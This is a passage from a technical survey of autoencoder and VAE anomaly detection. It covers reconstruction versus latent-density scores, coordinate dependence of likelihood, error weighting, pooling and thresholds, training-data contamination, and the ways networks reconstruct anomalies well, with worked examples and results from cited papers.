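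Das and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians whose true density they knew. The learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979 across a grid of points, with the largest differences far from the peaks.

Simulated particle jets were a harder case, and their true density is unknown. Das and colleagues therefore trained one model on each of two types of jet. They compared the difference between the models' scaled errors with the log-ratio of the densities, as estimated by a classifier trained on labelled jets, and found a correlation of 0.851. They had to choose $T$ by hand because learning it often gave the wrong scale. A classifier could also easily tell the generated jet images from real ones. The method works convincingly in two dimensions, but for images the link to density is only approximate.

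### The two terms of a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an approximate likelihood built into its training. For each entry of the latent representation, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ instead of a single value, and the decoder rebuilds the input from a random draw. A fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian, describes which codes to expect. For a decoder that assumes noise of variance $s^2$, training minimises

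$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|x-\hat{x}|^2}{2s^2} + \frac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right) .$$

Apart from a constant, this sum is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$ under the model. The first term is the reconstruction term, and the second is the code penalty, which grows when the code lies far from the centre of the prior or when the encoder specifies it very precisely. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) identifies the average penalty with the rate in lossy compression theory, which is the amount of information the code carries. The penalty is thus the counterpart of code length, which rises for rare inputs even when their squared error does not.

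For the two-variable example, a linear VAE with one latent dimension and $s^2 = 1$, trained to its optimum, gives these values:

| Point | Reconstruction term | Code penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | 0.6 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| (0, 3) | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

The sums differ by 8, which is exactly the difference in log-density. The reconstruction term catches inputs that break the relations between variables, and the penalty catches inputs that respect those relations but lie in an unusual position. The penalty alone would miss (0, 30), because the encoder gives it the same code as the centre of the data and therefore the same penalty, 1.8. In a deep VAE, the sum only gives a bound on the log-density, and training does not directly constrain how the encoder treats strange inputs.

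Researchers have disagreed about which terms to include in the score. *Anomaly Detection for imbalanced datasets with Deep Generative Models* (2018) argues for both, since the reconstruction term alone does not estimate the likelihood. *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) trains on both terms but drops the penalty from the score. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization using Variational Auto-Encoders* (2019), the reconstruction term separated anomalies less well than the penalty or the sum, except in severely constrained models, such as those with very few latent dimensions. *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* (2026) still adds the two terms.

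*Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (Cohen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on simulated jet images, using 14 network designs, each with three ways of scaling the pixels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, scores from the code alone often caught more anomalies than the error, although many had a lower AUROC. The best code-based score also depended on the scaling. A score computed only from the $\sigma_j$ did well when the pixels were divided by a constant and very poorly when they were on a logarithmic scale. These results give no general reason to prefer one term, so the choice needs testing on the data and at the false positive rate of the intended application.

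### Plausible readings in impossible combinations

The two terms differ most clearly for faults in which every sensor reading looks ordinary by itself. In *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) studied recorded attacks on industrial testbeds. These included WADI, a water-distribution system with 123 channels of sensor and control data, and HAI, an industrial control system with 59. They cut the recordings into windows of 60 time steps and called an attack window difficult if its most extreme channel average was no higher than the 99th percentile for normal training data.

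Their model is a VAE whose prior is a mixture of Gaussians, intended to represent the plant's operating regimes, such as idling or running at full load. They compared the reconstruction residual, rescaled for the usual size and correlation of the errors, with a latent term that measures how improbable the code is under the nearest regime. The AUROC on difficult faults was:

| Score | WADI | HAI |
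|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction residual | 0.490 | 0.689 |
| Latent term | 0.663 | 0.760 |
| Sum of both | 0.494 | 0.689 |

On WADI the residual was no better than guessing. Adding the latent term hardly helped on either system, although the sum is the natural likelihood score for this model. The residual covers hundreds of features and the code only 10 or 16 dimensions, so variation in the residual probably swamps the latent signal.

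Apartsin and Aperstein attribute the failure to a difference between the states a decoder can reproduce and the states normal operation is likely to enter. A decoder that has learned several regimes can also produce the states between them. To test this on WADI, they made 1,000 artificial inputs by averaging pairs of normal windows from different regimes. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.08, so the model usually rebuilt these artificial states better than real ones. Scoring with a density fitted to the codes instead gave an AUROC of 0.72.

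Part of that result would occur even with PCA. PCA's residual for the average of two windows is the average of their residuals, so its squared error can't exceed the mean of their two errors, and independent noise in the windows partly cancels. The very low AUROC therefore reflects smoothing as well as the decoder's ability to interpolate between regimes. But the difficult attacks on WADI were not averages, and the autoencoder's error on them still had an AUROC of only 0.43.

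The replacement score doesn't use the decoder and instead sums two measures of the code. The first is the negative log-density under a mixture of up to 80 Gaussians fitted to the codes of normal data. The second is the negative log-density under the nearest regime, not weighted by how common that regime is, so that a start-up or a rare manoeuvre doesn't raise an alarm merely because it is rare. This protection is only partial, because the mixture in the first measure does weight its components by frequency.

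Over five training runs, this score averaged 0.685 on WADI and 0.801 on HAI, compared with 0.475 and 0.695 for the residual. Apartsin and Aperstein then fitted separate models to groups of correlated channels, so that a hundred healthy sensors would not mask a fault in a few. This raised the figures to 0.796 and 0.849.

The WADI figures rest on only 19 difficult windows, and retraining the model doesn't add faults to the test. HAI had 167 windows from 26 attacks. The final detector's AUROC on HAI fell to 0.675 under a stricter definition of difficulty, which also excluded windows with an extreme minimum, maximum, range or similar statistic. Apartsin and Aperstein developed the channel grouping on the same benchmarks and recommend testing it on other systems.

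On a third testbed, the water-treatment plant SWaT, the residual was the best single score, at 0.965 against 0.952 for the latent density. All 38 difficult windows there came from one attack, but the result shows that some faults do appear in the error. The detector therefore includes an optional residual, which it disables if the residual is much higher on held-out normal data than on the normal data used for fitting. This check, which uses no attack data, disabled the residual on WADI and kept it on HAI and SWaT. Codes can't fully replace errors either, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data, as Bouman and Heskes warn.

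### Density depends on the coordinates

Reconstruction error doesn't measure density, but one could model the density directly. *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events* (2026) does this for collisions recorded by CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, and scores each event by $-\log p(x)$. One stated advantage is that the likelihood does not depend on a choice of compressed representation. The likelihood still depends on the choice of coordinates.

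A non-linear change of coordinates lowers the density where it stretches the space and raises it where it squeezes the space. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, give an example that fits the speed and energy of a particle. Suppose that the energy $y$ has density $k e^{-ky}$, and that in suitable units $y = z^2$, where $z$ is the speed. The density of the speed is then

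$$p(z) = 2kz\,e^{-kz^2} .$$

The same particle at rest has the highest possible probability density when described by its energy and zero density when described by its speed. Replacing energy with its percentile in the data makes the density uniform, so no particle is rarer than any other.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that the ranking can be changed almost at will. For any continuous function with a positive lower limit, they construct an invertible change of coordinates under which the density at every point equals that function. It requires stretching only one coordinate, by the ratio of the old density to the desired one. Fixing the overall distribution in advance, for example as a standard Gaussian, doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier and leave the distribution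 as a whole unchanged. Both results assume a perfect model of the density, so more data or a better network would not remove the problem. (Imperfect models add problems of their own, including a tendency to give simple images high likelihoods.)

Reconstruction error is even more sensitive to coordinates, since a change of units can reverse how it ranks points. Suppose the second variable in the two-variable example is a length in metres. If it is recorded in centimetres instead, its standard deviation becomes 100, and PCA keeps it instead of the first variable. The point (0, 3), now written (0, 300), has an error of zero, and (50, 0) has an error of 2,500. The ranking by density stays the same, because changing units divides every density by the same constant.

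Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data, an anomaly should remain an anomaly under any invertible description of the same object. They accept that people rarely choose coordinates to mislead a detector, but point out that cameras and image processing transform the data for reasons unrelated to anomalies. An engineer who rejects the principle may have a good reason for preferring one scale, but that reason is prior knowledge about which inputs should count as anomalous, and Le Lan and Dinh want users to state that knowledge openly.

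One way to score anomalies is by the ratio of the data's density to a second density that describes where anomalies are expected. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Plain likelihood is the special case in which the second density is uniform, so it implicitly assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the user chose.

Physicists can sometimes learn a useful ratio without labelled anomalies. Amram and colleagues describe training a classifier to distinguish events in a narrow range of masses, where a new particle might appear, from a background estimate based on events outside that range. If the estimate is accurate, any difference the classifier finds must come from the new particle. If there is no new particle, the classifier learns random differences and is useless for finding anomalies. Amram and colleagues recommend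 outlier scores, whether based on error or density, when this comparison is impossible or when the goal is to flag single events in real time.

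## From error to alarm: weighting, pooling, thresholds and contaminated training data

A model that reconstructs a million-pixel photograph produces an error for each pixel, but an inspector needs a single yes or no. Someone has to decide how much each error counts, how to combine the errors into one score, and how high that score must be to raise an alarm. A poor choice at any of these steps can mean that an anomaly is missed even though the model reconstructed it badly, or that there are so many false alarms that the inspector overlooks the real one.

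### Weighting the errors

Features that the model usually rebuilds badly dominate the raw squared error. In the three-variable example, this gave a point ten standard deviations from the mean a score slightly below average. The usual correction divides each error by $\tau_j$, the standard deviation of that feature's errors on normal data:

$$s(x)=\sum_j \frac{(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2}{\tau_j^2} .$$

The same point now scores 100, compared with an average of 2 (1 for each variable that PCA dropped). But if a valve hardly moved during training, its $\tau_j$ is close to zero, and a harmless adjustment produces a very large score. Engineers can set a minimum for $\tau_j$ or leave such features out.

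The model also reconstructs some normal inputs better than others. Suppose a machine's usual error is 1 when idling and 10 at full load. A fault that raises the idling error to 5 makes it five times the usual level, yet the fault still scores lower than normal running at full load. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) therefore adapts the score to the typical errors in the same part of the latent space, and reports better detection on a wide range of benchmarks. In the example, this works only if the encoder still gives the faulty machine a code typical of idling.

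For images, squared error compares each pixel in isolation. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows. If the original and rebuilt windows have mean brightness $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, then

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)} ,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for brightness between 0 and 1. Identical windows give 1. Suppose the original has a mean brightness of 0.5 and a texture with a standard deviation of 0.1. A copy with the right texture that is 0.1 too bright has a mean squared error of 0.01, and so does a flat grey copy with no texture at all. SSIM is 0.98 for the bright copy and 0.08 for the flat one. This suits a fabric inspector who cares about the weave and not about the lamp. It doesn't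 suit someone looking for faint, even stains, because SSIM barely responds to a uniform change in brightness.

Perceptual distances pass the input and its reconstruction through a network trained for another task, such as recognising objects, and compare the network's internal activations. A texture that the decoder shifts by one pixel may then add little to the score, although it causes a large squared error. However, the distance covers only differences that affect those activations, and a network trained on everyday photographs may respond weakly to a hairline crack.

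### Pooling the errors into one score

Averaging over a large image can make a small defect disappear. Take an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels in which the model's ordinary errors are independent Gaussian noise with a mean square of 0.001. A dent covers a block of 10 × 10 pixels and adds a difference of 0.5 to each. A third image has no dent, but one faulty camera pixel is off by 1. The scores are approximately:

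| Pooling method | Ordinary image | Dent | Faulty camera pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | 0.001000 | 0.001025 | 0.001001 |
| Mean of the 100 largest errors | 0.017 | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| Largest single error | 0.025 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Largest average over a 10 × 10 block | 0.0018 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

The dent raises the mean error by 2.5%. If differences in lighting and focus give the mean errors of ordinary images a standard deviation of 10%, the dent adds only a quarter of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. The dent stands out if the maximum error is used instead, but the faulty camera pixel then scores even higher.

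Averaging the $k$ largest errors, known as top-k pooling, is a compromise that works best when $k$ is close to the size of the defect. With $k = 10{,}000$, the dent would raise the score by only about 30%. Averaging over small blocks before taking the maximum works best here because the dent's pixels are adjacent. Unlike the noise in this example, real errors often cluster along the edges of objects, where a slight misalignment produces a line of large errors, so block averages can raise false alarms there.

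The mean works better for a faint change across the whole image, such as a film of dust on a product, because random variation between pixels averages out. The same choice arises with sensor data, which is why Apartsin and Aperstein modelled the channels in groups.

### Setting the threshold

*Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (Diehl, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 97.3% for an autoencoder on the texture images of MVTec AD, a public dataset of industrial inspection photographs. A factory using such a detector would still have to choose a threshold.

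The standard method is to run the trained model on normal inputs held out from training and set the threshold at a high quantile of their errors. The 99th percentile gives a false positive rate of about 1% if future normal inputs resemble the held-out ones. With 1,000 held-out inputs, only ten lie above this threshold, and the true rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points. Even setting the threshold at the largest of $n$ held-out errors gives an average false positive rate of $1/(n+1)$, so a very low rate requires a lot of normal data.

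Errors on the training data give a threshold that is too low, because training has adjusted the model to those particular inputs, including their noise. This happens even with a model that returns the training mean for every input. With ten training points from a distribution of variance 1, its average squared error is 0.9 on those points and 1.1 on new ones. A network with millions of weights can adapt to its training data far more closely. (Later sections give measured gaps for image models.)

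A threshold set on training scores can cause many false alarms if new normal inputs score modestly higher. Suppose each score is the sum of 100 independent squared Gaussian errors, and scores on new normal inputs are 20% higher than on the training data. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the training scores then flags about 17% of new normal inputs instead of 1%.

Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) report a similar failure in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder on handwritten zeros with 5% twos mixed in as anomalies, and set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the training errors. As training continued, the detector caught almost all anomalies but also flagged more and more normal test images, until it flagged nearly all of them.

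Beggel and colleagues blame the growing overlap between the errors on zeros and twos, but overlap alone can't explain so many false alarms. A tenth of the training images have errors above the threshold, and even if all of those images were zeros, they would make up only 10.5% of the training zeros. The remaining false alarms must occur because new zeros have higher errors than the training zeros. Setting the threshold on held-out zeros would have raised it and reduced the false alarms, but more twos would have been missed.

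### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, depends heavily on how common anomalies are. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are anomalies, and the detector flags a fraction $d$ of anomalies and a fraction $f$ of normal inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f} .$$

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an anomaly, the detector catches 90% of anomalies, and its false positive rate is 1%. In a million inputs, the detector catches 90 of the 100 anomalies. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 inputs, so only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

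For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% with no loss of detection. The user would need about 110,000 held-out normal inputs to set that threshold with ten of them above it. The user could instead raise an alarm only after two high scores in a row. If the scores were independent, this would lower detection to 81% and the false positive rate to 0.01%, and about 45% of alarms would be real. Successive readings from a machine are rarely independent, though, and an odd but harmless state that produces one high score will often produce the next one too.

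The same effect appears in Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to rebuild the activity logs of harmless users in a simulated organisation. They then ran three standard outlier detectors on the reconstruction errors instead of setting a fixed threshold. One test set had 70 malicious users among 100, and another had 5 among 125. Two of the three detectors caught every malicious user in both sets, but their precision was 99% in the first and 42% in the second.

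The difference came mostly from the mix of users. The detector flagged one of 30 harmless users in the first set and seven of 120 in the second, so its false positive rate rose only from 3.3% to 5.8%. The full dataset behind the second set has 5 malicious and 3,995 harmless users. At a 5.8% false positive rate, the detector would raise about 233 false alarms there, and about 2% of its alarms would be for malicious users.

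False alarms also increase when normal behaviour changes, for instance when a plant runs under new conditions. One response is to keep adapting the model to recent data. Sun and Fink (2025) warn in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* that if those data contain a fault, the model may learn it as normal. Their system handles control settings separately from sensor measurements, on the assumption that a new control setting does not by itself indicate a fault. This reduces the risk, but any detector that learns from unlabelled data can still learn anomalies as normal.

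### Anomalies in the training data

Contamination (unlabelled anomalies in the training data) matters most when a model is flexible and trains for a long time. In the experiment by Beggel and colleagues, the autoencoder rebuilt zeros better than twos after 100 or 1,000 passes through the data, but it did not yet rebuild zeros accurately. It converged only after more than 4,000 passes, and by then it rebuilt the zeros and twos in its training set about equally well.

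The model learns to reconstruct zeros first, which fits the simplified decoder calculation, where a pattern in 5% of inputs takes 19 times as long to learn as one in 95%. Beggel and colleagues suggest that the twos catch up because, once the errors on zeros are small, the remaining large errors on twos produce large gradients that direct the later updates. Stopping training early preserves the difference in error but leaves normal inputs poorly reconstructed.

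*Modified Autoencoder Training and Scoring for Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Merrill and Eskandarian, 2020) proposed three remedies. The first stops training at the "knee", where a curve of training progress flattens. The second, percentile loss, aims to keep anomalous examples from contributing to the updates. The third, cumulative error scoring, uses an input's errors throughout training instead of only its final error.

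The decoder calculation indicates why cumulative scores might work. The squared error of a pattern with frequency $f$ and initial squared error $a^2$ shrinks as $a^2 e^{-2\eta f t}$, and its total over a long training run is

$$\int_0^\infty a^2 e^{-2\eta f t}\,dt = \frac{a^2}{2\eta f} .$$

The final error is zero for every pattern, but the total error over training is inversely proportional to the pattern's frequency, so a pattern in 5% of inputs scores 19 times as high as an equally large one in 95%. Real training will follow this idealised calculation only loosely. Scoring a new input this way also requires saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

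Beggel and colleagues also tested lower contamination rates, measuring balanced accuracy, the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal inputs passed. For handwritten digits, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.69 with 1% contamination and 0.68 with 0.1%, or about six images. It did equally well on digits it had never seen in training. Contamination therefore explains little of its weak performance at these rates. The threshold set on training errors is a more likely cause.

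A test on industrial data found much larger effects. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal records from the water-treatment testbed SWaT and added recorded attacks equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal training data. They scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks caught. These are the results for randomly chosen attack records:

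| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 after contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 0.566 (10% added) |
| Autoencoder for 30-step sequences | 0.881 | 0.440 (1% added) |
| PCA | 0.813 | at least 0.768 (any amount) |

PCA started behind both autoencoders but finished well ahead. This may be because PCA keeps a rare pattern only if it adds enough variance, and can't memorise individual records. Large anomalies that resemble each other can still add enough variance for PCA to keep them. The autoencoder had far more freedom. Its narrowest layer had 64 units, more than the 44 readings in each record, so the layer sizes did not force it to compress anything.

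Two features of the design affect how far these figures apply elsewhere. Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold using clean, labelled validation data that included attacks, which few users would have. However, they split the records for the ordinary autoencoder at random, so neighbouring moments of one attack could end up in both the training and test data. At 10% contamination, they added over 70% of the attack records available for training. A model that memorises those records will do worse on near-copies in the test data than on a new kind of attack.

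Farina and colleagues, by contrast, saw hardly any drop in performance at 10% contamination, possibly because their model's six-number bottleneck left little room for patterns that did not help it reconstruct most images. The jets and the plant data differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the model's capacity and how similar the anomalies are to each other.

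### Separating outliers during training

Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, proposed a way to train on contaminated data without learning the outliers. They split the data matrix $X$, with one record per row, into two parts, $X = L + S$. The autoencoder has to rebuild only $L$, while $S$ absorbs whatever it can't rebuild. A penalty on the length of each row of $S$, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, keeps most rows at zero. The algorithm starts with $S = 0$ and repeats these steps:

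1. Subtract $S$ from $X$ and train the autoencoder on the remainder for a few passes.
2. Set $L$ to the autoencoder's reconstruction.
3. Set $S$ to the difference $X - L$.
4. Shorten every row of $S$ by $\lambda$, and set rows no longer than $\lambda$ to zero.

When the split stops changing, the records with non-zero rows in $S$ are the suspected outliers.

For example, let $\lambda = 2$. A record whose error vector has length 1.5 gets a zero row in $S$, so the autoencoder trains on the whole record in the next round. If the error vector has length 10, a part of length 8 stays in $S$, and the autoencoder's next target is its own reconstruction plus the remaining part, of length 2. However strange a record is, its next target is never further than $\lambda$ from its current reconstruction. With a very small $\lambda$, the algorithm flags nearly everything, and with a very large one it flags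 nothing and reduces to ordinary training.

The method assumes that normal data compress well and outliers do not. A single corrupted record fits this assumption, but a thousand records of the same fault are easy to compress and may end up in $L$, while rare but legitimate records may end up in $S$. The first round trains on all the data, so with too many passes the network may learn the outliers before the algorithm can separate them. Zhou and Paffenroth used five passes per round.

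They tested it on 4,859 handwritten fours mixed with 265 other digits. It reached an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for isolation forest, a standard method that isolates outliers by randomly partitioning the data. They used the labels to choose $\lambda$ and to tune isolation forest, so a user without labels should expect lower scores from both. The test didn't include an ordinary autoencoder, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the split.

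*Probabilistic Robust Autoencoders for Outlier Detection* (2021) starts from a stricter rule that either includes a record in training or excludes it, so that it has no influence on the model. The training objective adds up the squared errors of the included records and subtracts $\lambda$ for each of them. Including a record therefore lowers the objective only if its squared error is below $\lambda$.

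Beggel and colleagues instead use latent codes to identify suspected anomalies and remove them from the training data. They train an adversarial autoencoder, which uses a second network to push the codes towards a chosen distribution, and repeatedly drop the records with the most unusual codes. On handwritten digits with 1% contamination, balanced accuracy was 0.69 for an ordinary autoencoder, 0.91 for the adversarial autoencoder without this cleaning and 0.94 with it, so most of the gain came from the different model and score. Cleaning helped more in a harder test with pullovers as anomalies among T-shirts, where it raised balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.81.

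In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues clean the data before training the final detector. They train an autoencoder for only ten iterations and record how much the similarity between each input and its reconstruction fluctuates. They then use an outlier detector to find inputs with unusual fluctuations and discard them. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, this raised F1 by 11.2% on average, but it did not work well on heavily contaminated data. The method also discards inputs even when the data is clean, and on contaminated data it can remove up to a tenth of the normal inputs. If those include a rare but legitimate state, the final detector will probably raise an alarm whenever that state occurs.

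Donné, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, compared five remedies, including Zhou and Paffenroth's, on four industrial datasets. Another of the five trains models on different subsets of the data and compares each record's error in models that trained on it with its error in models that did not, which can reveal a record that a model has memorised. The remedies helped most on time series, but the gains varied between datasets and required much more computation. The researchers raised the contamination rate by removing normal records rather than adding anomalies, so at high rates the models also had less normal data to learn from.

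## Anomalies that are rebuilt well

A trained model's range is the set of all outputs it can produce. It usually extends beyond the normal data, because training doesn't constrain errors away from those data. An anomaly has an error of zero if it lies in the range and the encoder gives it the code that the decoder maps back to it. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* calls this outlier reconstruction. The range of a non-linear network is usually curved, unlike PCA's infinite flat subspace, but it also extends into regions without data.

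### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function plus a constant. If an input keeps moving away from the data in one direction, it eventually passes the last point where any unit switches on or off, and from there the network's output follows a straight line.

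Bouman and Heskes illustrate this effect on the error with data on a diagonal. Suppose every normal input has the form $(a, a)$, with $a$ between 0 and 1. An encoder with a single ReLU can compute $h = \max(0, (x_1+x_2)/2)$, and the decoder can return $(h, h)$. This network perfectly rebuilds all the normal data, but also (1000, 1000). It turns (−5, −5) into (0, 0), with a summed squared error of 50. A second network that adds 10 inside the encoder's ReLU and subtracts it in the decoder would rebuild (−5, −5) perfectly too. Both networks have a training error of zero, so training does not favour the one that detects more anomalies.

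*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks, using a simplified theory of training. Along any direction from the origin, the prediction converges to a linear function at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. In the paper's experiments, predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range. A linear prediction gives a small reconstruction error only if the decoder still undoes what the encoder does in that region.

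Bouman and Heskes tested how often the encoder and decoder match, using small networks with two inputs and a one-number code. They trained the first on 100 points from a single Gaussian cluster. They found an area well outside the data where reconstruction was near-perfect, with lower errors than in much of the area occupied by the normal data. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, but the errors were still worryingly low. A banana-shaped data set gave even larger areas of near-perfect reconstruction, and a much bigger network had the same problem.

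Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for very large and very small inputs, did better. A sigmoid network trained on one cluster rebuilt points well along the cluster's main direction only about as far as the data reached. But a network trained on two clusters also rebuilt a band of points between them better than it rebuilt many normal points.

Bouman and Heskes associate the safer behaviour with smooth activation functions, but smoothness may not be enough. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the output of a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. The advantage of sigmoids probably comes from levelling off on both sides.

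### Images that are not digits

Autoencoders for images often end in a sigmoid layer that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so their outputs can't continue in a straight line for long. Bouman and Heskes therefore also tested a convolutional autoencoder with such a layer. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave it a code of only two numbers. They decoded each point on a grid of codes into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured the reconstruction error.

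One area of low error lay outside the region of codes that the training digits occupied. The image decoded from the code (−4.2, −5.2) shared some strokes with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any normal digit was 8.47. (These figures are presumably sums over pixels, since a mean squared error can't exceed 1 for pixels between 0 and 1.) A detector using this error would rank the non-digit as more normal than every training image.

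This comparison overstates the danger in one respect. Any image the decoder produces lies in the learned range by construction, whereas real digits, and usually real anomalies, contain details that two numbers can't describe. The experiment proves that a clear non-digit can have a very low error, but it doesn't measure how often real anomalies do.

A second model, trained on the digits 0 and 1, had a small area of low error where the codes of the two classes met. An image from that area mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 1.61. Another low-error area with few training digits produced a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which most users would accept as normal. Some generalisation beyond the training data is therefore desirable, but the error doesn't distinguish the slanted 1 from the mixture of 0 and 1.

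The problem appeared in only some runs, depending on the random seed and on which digits counted as normal. An area of low error could vanish after one pass through the training data and return after the next. A user who has only normal data can't tell from the errors on that data whether their model has the problem. Bouman and Heskes recommend at least searching for such areas before using a model. A grid search is enough for a two-number code. For longer codes, they suggest a gradient-based search for decoded images that are far from the data but have low errors.

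### Gaps, tears and the shape of the data

Interpolation can hide the events that physicists want to find. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem and its opposite, in which normal points have large errors because of the overall shape of the data.

The simplest example is a circle of radius 1. One number, the angle, is enough to specify a point on it, so a one-number code would seem to suffice. But the encoder is continuous, and this forces at least one large error. Let $f(\varphi)$ be the code of the point at angle $\varphi$, and compare it with the code of the opposite point:

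$$g(\varphi) = f(\varphi) - f(\varphi + \pi) .$$

$g$ has the same size and the opposite sign half a turn further on, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that angle, two opposite points have the same code, so the decoder returns the same output for both. The points are 2 apart, so the output is at least 1 away from one of them. So some normal point has a squared error of at least 1, regardless of the network's size or how long it trains.

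In the experiments of Batson and colleagues, the error at this break was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. When the training points were evenly spaced, the break appeared at a random angle. When one part of the circle had few training points, the break moved there, because that gave the lowest average error. The sparse points then had high errors, but only because the circle had to break somewhere. On a curve with two ends, the network rebuilt a sparse stretch as well as the rest, and only the ends were rebuilt poorly. So rarity alone did not raise the error when the code could represent the curve without a break.

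The same problem occurs when a network encodes a sphere with two numbers. Batson and colleagues removed a band around the equator from the training data, thinking the network might leave the two halves separate. It occasionally did, but more often it reconstructed almost all of the missing band with low error and failed at one point along the equator. If the points in that band had been the anomalies, the detector would have missed nearly all of them.

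They then simulated a "bump hunt", a search for a new particle based on extra events at a particular mass. Each simulated event consisted of three particles, described by 12 numbers, but the laws of physics leave only five of these free to vary. They gave the autoencoder a five-number code and left out of the training data all events in which the squared combined mass of two of the particles was within 10% of a chosen value. They then tested the model on signal events with exactly that value.

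The signal events and the ordinary events had almost identical error distributions. A threshold of 0.01 caught about 0.07% of the signal and flagged about 0.03% of the ordinary events. The few large errors came from the shape of the data, a five-dimensional version of a sphere. Shorter codes gave large errors for both groups, and longer codes rebuilt both almost perfectly.

One possible remedy is to give the latent space the same shape as the data. For example, dividing a code of three numbers by its length places it on a sphere. Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025) tried this on simulated top quarks in *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*. Their normal events were two-step decays, with four degrees of freedom, and their anomalies were direct decays into three particles, with five.

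On events with realistic detector-style reconstruction, the best matched latent space had an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.725 for an ordinary four-number code. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The number of dimensions mattered far more. A five-number code reduced the error on normal events by a factor of nine, but the AUROC fell to 0.549, because five numbers are also enough to describe the anomalies. The model with the lowest error on normal data was one of the worst detectors.

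### How short the code has to be

In the extreme case of an overly broad range, the network copies every input. Some researchers blame missed anomalies on this "identical shortcut", but *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) argues that a sufficiently short code rules out this copying.

Their proof concerns the linear layers on either side of the code. Suppose the encoder computes $D$ features, compresses them linearly to $d$ latent numbers, and expands these back to $D$ features. To copy everything, the two weight matrices would have to satisfy

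$$W^{(1)}W^{(2)} = I_{D\times D} .$$

This is a set of $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknowns, from which Cai and colleagues conclude that copying is impossible if $d < D/2$. It is in fact impossible for any $d < D$, because the product of the two matrices has rank at most $d$ and so can't equal the identity.

They also describe what an ideal code would contain. They treat a diseased image as a healthy image with a lesion added. The code should then carry all the information in the healthy image and none about the lesion. Ordinary training only encourages the first part, so they propose shortening the code until it has just enough room for healthy images. They tested this on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain MRI scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021), with these AUROCs:

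| Code length | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
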